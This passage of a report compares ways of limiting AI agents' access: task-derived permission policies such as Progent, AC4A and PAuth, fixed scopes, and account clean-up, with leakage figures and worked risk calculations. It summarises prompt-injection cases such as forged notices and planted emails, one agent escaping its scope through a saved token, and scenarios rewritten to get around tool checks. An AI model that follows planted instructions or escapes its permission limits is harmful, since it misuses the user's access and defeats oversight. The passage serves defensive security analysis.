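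Leakage with Progent and AC4A differed by less than 0.009, but agents completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and only 50.5% with AC4A. Leakage is therefore a poor guide to how much a layer interferes with an agent's work. It comes from calls that an agent has little reason to make during an ordinary task, so blocking them rarely affects completion. But a task also depends on a few necessary calls, and refusing any one of them can end it. If a task needs five calls and a layer has an independent 90% chance of allowing each, it will allow all five only 59% of the time.

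Allowing more of the calls a task needs doesn't always lead to more completed tasks. Permission Assistant allowed more of the needed calls than Progent did, yet agents completed fewer tasks with it. Progent allowed every needed call in only 70 of the 92 tasks where the researchers could measure this, but agents completed as many tasks with it as without it. An agent can sometimes find another way to do a task after a call is blocked, and Progent helps by giving the agent the reason for the block.

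When the smaller Haiku-4.5 replaced Sonnet-5, all four research systems allowed fewer of the needed calls, and leakage rose for three of them. AC4A's leakage fell to 0.090, but the drop in completed tasks it caused grew from 35 points to 46, so the weaker model had mostly made it more restrictive.

### When the request doesn't say enough

Many requests leave out information that a precise policy needs. In Sharma and Grossman's example, a user asks an agent to find a good flight, and the agent buys one. A model writing the policy has to guess whether the user wanted the agent to make the purchase.

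The rent task has a similar gap, because the user doesn't state the new rent. Sharma and colleagues tested the correct amount, $1,200, and three wrong ones: zero, one cent, and $12,000 entered in the wrong format. Progent and AC4A allowed all four. A policy written before anyone has read the notice can't name the right amount, so it has to accept a range of amounts or reject them all. CaMeL refused all four, probably because the amount came from a file that an outsider could have altered.

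Of the four research systems, only Permission Assistant got every amount right. But it hadn't read the notice either, and may have rejected the wrong amounts just because they were implausible for a rent payment. The test doesn't show whether it would have refused $1,300.

A system could ask the user to confirm its interpretation of the task before it starts. This would help with the flight, but the tenant would have to open the landlord's notice to confirm the amount, which is part of the work they wanted the agent to do.

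### When the agent discovers a new need

Updating the policy during a task can make it both more useful and tighter. When Sharma and colleagues stopped Progent from updating its first policy, leakage rose from 0.103 to 0.161, while sufficiency hardly changed. Most of the calls behind these figures were tested early in a task, before Progent had narrowed the policy much. When they tested calls at every stage, leakage was only 0.034.

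Updates can also remove permissions the agent still needs. In 16 cases, Progent allowed a legitimate call at one point in a task but refused it at another, even though both points were part of a valid way to do the task.

Widening a policy is riskier, because a genuine new need and an attacker's instruction can arrive in the same email. PAuth has the user confirm details that the request leaves unspecified. If a user wants a message sent to the third address in a contacts file, the mail service can't work out that address from the request, so it asks the user to approve the call. Alternatively, the agent can look up the address first and put it in the request, highlighted, for the user to check and sign. Either way, a task with many such details would bring back the approval prompts that people tend to click through.

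Deriving permissions from the task doesn't help if the attacker controls information the task is supposed to use. Suppose someone forges the landlord's notice and raises the rent to $5,000. The user asked the agent to follow the notice, so even a perfect policy for that request would allow the payment. Shi and colleagues explicitly leave out attacks that need only the permissions the task requires.

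### Different answers to the same request

A model may write a different policy each time it reads the same request. Sharma and colleagues ran each system three times on identical inputs. AC4A's leakage was 0.111, 0.136 and 0.096, which varied by more than the gap between the best and worst of the four research systems in the main results. Progent's overall leakage barely changed, even though its decisions on individual calls varied. Across the five layers, any two runs of the same layer agreed on 91% to 98% of calls.

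Even a small disagreement can affect many calls. In one repeat run, AC4A allowed 152 unneeded calls that it had blocked the first time and blocked 22 legitimate calls that it had allowed before. An administrator who tested a task couldn't be sure that the agent would get the same permissions the next time. A company could save and reuse the policy for a task it repeats often, but the agent would then have a fixed, though much narrower, set of permissions again.

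### When the request itself is the attack

Progent and PAuth both treat the user's request as trustworthy. That is sensible when an employee types the request, but employees also paste in text from emails and web pages, and a customer service agent may take requests directly from strangers. If an attacker can write part of the request, the system may turn what the attacker wants into permissions and then enforce them.

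PAuth's signature proves that nobody changed the request after the user signed it, but the user may have signed it without reading all of it. PAuth's designers assume that users check every task carefully before they submit it. In one AC4A mode, a model grants the agent whatever permission it is missing, and Sharma and Grossman say this mode isn't secure at all. Companies can reduce the danger by setting a limit on the agent's permissions that no request can raise. Progent allows this through general rules that take priority over the policy for each task, so a company could forbid an agent to reset passwords whatever the request contains.

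### From simulated tasks to a real company

Ajar's results come from one benchmark and can't show that lower leakage prevents more attacks. AgentDojo's standard attack failed against the agent that Sharma and colleagues used even without protection, so the layers had no successful attacks to prevent. The benchmark's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels for whether a task needs a call. The rest are based on the researchers' rules, under which a call is unneeded if it reaches the goal with a tool that the reference solution doesn't use.

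A leakage of 0.1 is a share of the calls the researchers chose to test, so it also doesn't mean that a tenth of an employee's blast radius would remain. Those calls use values already present in the simulation, and an attacker could invent others. A company's agent may also have a command-line tool that accepts any instruction, which is much harder to write rules for than a payment tool with separate fields for the amount and the recipient.

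Office work is also less tidy than AgentDojo's tasks, which have a definite end and a model solution so that software can grade them. In an office, people use many applications and often change their minds halfway through a job. The study didn't measure how much time or money the layers added, although all five call a language model.

To run Ajar on its own work, a company would first need to know which calls each task requires. It could have staff write reference solutions for a few dozen common tasks and test on those. But it would have no solutions to compare against for unusual requests, where a policy-writing model is most likely to make mistakes.

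## The remedies compared on one employee's account

The sales operations manager's 100 permissions have a weighted reach of 390, and the 17 she uses account for 57 of that. She and the amounts of access her agent needs in the calculations below are hypothetical. The harm weights come from Sharma and colleagues, and a leakage rate of 10% is close to what they measured for four research systems. The first figures leave out the administrator's account.

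### Each remedy alone

Suppose the agent's regular work needs eight permissions, six with a weight of 1 and two with a weight of 3. A typical task needs three of them, with weights of 1, 1 and 3. With just-in-time access, the agent gets all 100 permissions for two hours in a 168-hour week.

| Remedy | Calculation | Weighted reach left |
|---|---|---|
| None, or role mining that reproduces her permissions exactly | – | 390 |
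| Access review that removes 27% of the unused reach | 390 − 0.27 × 333 | 300 |
| Perfect usage-based removal | 390 − 333 | 57 |
| Fixed agent scope | 6 × 1 + 2 × 3 | 12 |
| Just-in-time grant of everything | 390 × 2 ÷ 168 | 4.6 on average, 390 at its peak |
| Task-derived permissions, perfect policy | 1 + 1 + 3 | 5 |
| Task-derived permissions, 10% leakage | 5 + 0.1 × 385 | 43.5 |

The figure of 57 holds only if the company finds and removes all 83 unused permissions. Motive cut the permissions of its quality-assurance role by 63%, and the same percentage cut at every weight would leave the manager with 146.

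The average of 4.6 applies to brief misuse of a stolen credential, but an attacker who plants text for the agent to read can use all 390. If half of all attacks were of each kind, the expected reach would be

0.5 × 4.6 + 0.5 × 390 ≈ 197

A just-in-time grant of only the eight permissions would peak at 12, so most of the protection against planted text comes from granting fewer permissions rather than from limiting how long they last.

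### If the task policy leaks more or less

The benchmark measured leakage as a share of test calls, not of an account's permissions, so applying its rate to a company account is an assumption. The permissions in the leaked 10% would also vary from task to task, so a policy might leave open a few harmless reads or let the agent send money.

The table shows how the result changes with the leakage rate. The last column assumes the company has already removed the manager's unused permissions, which reduces the excess that can leak from 385 to 52.

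| Leakage | Where the benchmark found a similar rate | Reach without clean-up | Reach after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Ideal policy | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| 2.2% | Permission Assistant with a decision history | 13.4 | 6.1 |
| 10% | The four research systems | 43.5 | 10.2 |
| 30% | Claude Code's auto mode | 120.5 | 20.6 |
| 35.5% | List of allowed tool names | 141.7 | 23.5 |

Without clean-up, the task policy beats perfect usage-based removal only if it leaks less than 13.5%. The research systems leak slightly less than that. To beat the fixed scope of eight permissions, the policy would have to leak less than 1.8%, and none of the tested systems did. Permission Assistant came closest, at 2.2%, when Sharma and colleagues gave it a history of earlier decisions. They built that history from the benchmark's own labels for other tasks, which a company wouldn't have. With the history, the system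 allowed 88% of the calls a task needed instead of 96%.

A company can also put the task policy inside the fixed scope. The policy can then leak only from the eight permissions, whose excess weight is 7, so a 10% leak leaves 5.7. This combination does better than either limit alone and needs no clean-up, as long as the fixed scope holds.

### If the agent escapes its limit

A fixed scope can fail, for instance if the agent finds a saved token on the manager's computer, as the agent at PocketOS did. Suppose that in one attack out of ten the agent escapes into everything the manager can do. The expected reach without clean-up is

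0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 390 = 49.8

and with perfect clean-up it is

0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 57 = 16.5

While the scope works, clean-up adds no protection, because the agent can use only the same eight permissions either way. If the scope fails, clean-up reduces the number of permissions the agent can use from 390 to 57. The average reduction is therefore 333 permissions multiplied by the probability that the scope fails.

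The administrator's account makes this benefit much larger. One of the manager's unused permissions lets her reset an administrator's password, which adds 2,000 to her reach. With a one-in-ten chance of escape, the expected reach is 249.8 without clean-up and still 16.5 with it. Removing that one permission would reduce the 249.8 to about 50, so a company that can't do a full clean-up could start with that permission.

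The one-in-ten figure is invented, and there is little evidence to replace it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as offline simulations and ran five models in them. They added defences to about half of the simulations. With checks on the agent's tools, such as lists of allowed actions, narrower credentials and spending caps, the agents caused harm in 26 of 730 runs, or 3.6%. They then changed some of the scenarios to get around the checks, for example by moving data to a path that a rule didn't mention. The agents caused harm in 98 of the 352 runs of the changed scenarios, or 28%.

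Those agents didn't gain an employee's full access, so 28% isn't an escape rate. If it were, the manager's expected reach would be 118 without clean-up and 25 with it.

Adding more layers helps less if one weakness defeats several of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule that the chances of failure can be multiplied if the layers fail independently. A fixed scope and a task policy that each fail one time in ten would then fail together one time in 100. But if the same gateway enforces both, a token that bypasses the gateway defeats them together, and the chance of both failing stays at one in ten. Clean-up doesn't depend on the gateway, because a permission the company has removed from the manager's account won't work with any token tied to that account.

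### Attacks on the employee

Limiting the agent does not protect the manager's own account. The security training organisation SANS Institute (2026) found in a survey that credential phishing caused 35% of identity attacks, and that only 55% of organisations contained such attacks within 24 hours.

In the earlier example, an attacker had a 5% chance of hijacking the manager's agent and a 2% chance of stealing her password. Multiplying each chance by the reach it would give an attacker produces the following:

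| Remedy | Through the agent | Through her password | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 7.8 | 27.3 |
| Fixed agent scope | 0.6 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Perfect clean-up | 2.9 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Both | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Here clean-up is the better single remedy, though it leaves the agent with nearly five times as much access as the fixed scope does. The fixed scope would be better only if the chance of a stolen password were below about 0.7%. But if the clean-up went only as far as Motive's and left 146, the total would be 10.2, slightly worse than with the fixed scope.

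Clean-up also limits agents the company doesn't know about. If the manager connects a second agent to her account without telling anyone, the second agent isn't restricted by the first one's scope, but it can't use permissions she no longer has. Cleaning up her account doesn't limit an agent that has its own account or uses its builder's credentials.

### Labour and blocked work

Supporters of agent limits can point out that clean-up is slow and disrupts people's work. Participants in the access-review experiment took eight seconds per decision. At that rate, checking 100 permissions for each of 1,000 employees would take about 220 hours. The company would then have to remove the unneeded permissions, restore any removed by mistake, and repeat the review as jobs changed. With agent limits, a company can choose a fixed scope once for each kind of agent and apply it to everyone who uses that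 agent. If the scope is too narrow, the manager can still do the work herself.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends going further and scoping permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity. Task scoping avoids much of the excess access in a fixed scope, but it can interrupt the agent often. If the clean-up removed eight permissions that the manager would need over the next year, she would have to ask for access eight times. If her agent does 20 tasks a day and a task policy wrongly withholds a permission in 23% of them, the agent would run into four or five problems every day. Some would be minor, because an agent can often find another way to finish.

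| Remedy | Main labour | Blocked work | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up | Checking every employee's access, repeatedly | Occasional, for employees and their agents | Anything that uses the employee's account |
| Fixed agent scope | Choosing permissions for each kind of agent and updating them | Tasks outside the agent's usual work | One kind of agent, unless it finds another credential |
| Just-in-time grants | Deciding on each request | Delays while the agent waits | Mostly credentials stolen between grants |
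| Task-derived permissions | Connecting each tool to the policy system and testing it | Possibly several tasks a day | Unneeded actions that pass through the system |

Companies put off limiting agents too. Zorz reports that when 1,100 decision-makers named their two main controls for AI, only a quarter picked explicit limits on what an agent may do, making it the least chosen control. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, blames friction. He says companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but rarely do.

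### Studies that compare remedies

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study in a real company that compares removing employees' unused permissions with limiting the agent. A few studies compare some of the remedies in simulations or in ordinary software.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of giving an agent access on the same 12 simulated workflows, each with four to seven steps. It counted one unit for every unneeded permission the agent held at each step, so an agent that held five permissions at a step that needed one would add four units. It also tested a small model, Qwen2 7B, on one email workflow. After the model sent an approved message, it received a planted instruction to send another to an outsider.

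| Access | Average excess | Planted email sent |
|---|---|---|
| Every permission in that field of work | 117.3 | 3 of 3 runs |
| Everything the task needs, from start to finish | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| Each permission from when the task first needs it, then kept | 13 | 3 of 3 |
| Only what the current step needs | 0 | 0 of 3 |

Limiting the agent's access to what the task needed removed 78% of the excess but didn't stop the attack, because the task required permission to send email. Even a perfect task policy would leave the manager's agent with the same weakness, since an attacker could still misuse its three permissions.

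The zeros in the last row follow from the design. Yu and colleagues told the system in advance which permission each step needed, and they describe it as an upper limit, not a product a company could deploy. Every step in the workflows needed exactly one permission, and none was needed twice, which makes withdrawing permissions unusually easy.

Noyan's *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* is the closest match to the calculations above. Noyan tested 100 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Limiting each agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions. The reduction was 84.2% when a small language model predicted what each task needed, and 84.4% when both methods were used.

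The role therefore added almost nothing while the model was working, like clean-up in the manager's case. Its small effect came from two tasks in which it removed a permission the agent needed. With both limits, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. In a direct comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, left 11% of tasks without a needed permission, compared with 21% for the small model, but granted nearly twice as much excess.

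Noyan also tested three rules against risky combinations, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites. The rules removed no additional access while the prediction model was in place. Without it, they cut three departments' access by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that average results understate the value of a backup layer, and that researchers should switch off the other layers to measure its effect.

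The small model's unneeded grants made up roughly 2% of the excess weight, far below the 10% assumed for the manager. At that rate, her agent would have about 13 instead of 43.5. But Noyan's permissions cover whole tools, so the 2% excludes calls that use the right tool on the wrong record. The model had also trained on tasks from the same six departments, and nobody attacked it.

Evidence from ordinary software also favours narrow scopes. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that serverless applications with a separate policy for each function had, on average, 3.6 times the permissions they needed, while those with one shared policy had 96 times. But developers chose which kind of policy to write, so those who wrote separate ones may already have been more careful.

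Wang and colleagues compared several defences, but grouped narrow credentials with other checks on tools, so their results don't show how much the credentials helped. None of the five models caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm actions or when software tracked where data came from. However, one model finished a smaller share of its tasks with confirmation, 7 of 27 compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The simulated user also approved only what the task had asked for, and real people are much less reliable.

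Their collection of incidents suggests that none of these remedies would prevent all harm. Of 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker, and the most common cause, in 23 cases, was an action on the wrong target. An agent that deletes the wrong database may need permission to delete the right one, so preventing the mistake requires limits on which resources the agent can act on as well as which kinds of operation it can perform.

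### Agent access and incident rates

The main evidence linking agents' access to actual incidents is the vendor survey described earlier, Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). In it, 76% of companies with over-privileged AI reported an incident, compared with 17% of the rest. A market research firm carried out the survey by telephone in December 2025. The incident rate includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. 35% of companies had confirmed an AI-related incident, and another 24% only suspected one.

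The gap is too large to be chance, but other differences between the companies may explain part of it. Incident rates ranged from 84% in financial services to 36% in media and entertainment, and Teleport thinks the industries with the highest rates are further along in using AI. Companies that were confident about their AI had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the others, perhaps also because they use it more. A company that runs more agents has more opportunities for incidents, and may also have given its agents more access.

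The order of events is also unclear, because respondents described their agents' access and their incidents in the same interview. Someone whose agent had just caused trouble would be more likely to say it had too much access.

Teleport calls access the best predictor of incidents, which is weaker than saying that access causes them. *2026 Research* (Pitts, 2026), a post on Teleport's blog, makes the stronger claim that least privilege can reduce incident rates by up to 4.5 times. The survey can't support that claim, because no company in it changed its agents' access and measured the result.

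According to InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026), another survey, by the identity company Lumos, found that 96% of organisations had experienced an identity-related incident in the past year and 55% named excessive privilege as a contributing factor. The survey covers people's accounts as well as agents, and doesn't separate unneeded permissions from those used every day.

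Lists of incidents can't fill the gap. They leave out the agents that caused none, so they can't show whether those agents had less access. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events in *The Agent Incident Registry* and warn against using them to estimate failure rates or how well controls work. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists large studies of how well defences work in real deployments as future work.

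Parkinson and colleagues propose an experiment that would compare four groups of agents: those given no information about privilege, those told to use less of it, those shown its costs, and those shown its costs and held to a budget. It would measure completed tasks and the extra access agents held over time, but it wouldn't test cleaning up employee accounts. To test that, a company could clean up accounts in some teams, limit agents in others, do both in a third group, and do neither in the rest. Serious incidents are probably too rare to compare directly, so researchers would have to plant harmless test instructions and record which systems each agent could reach.
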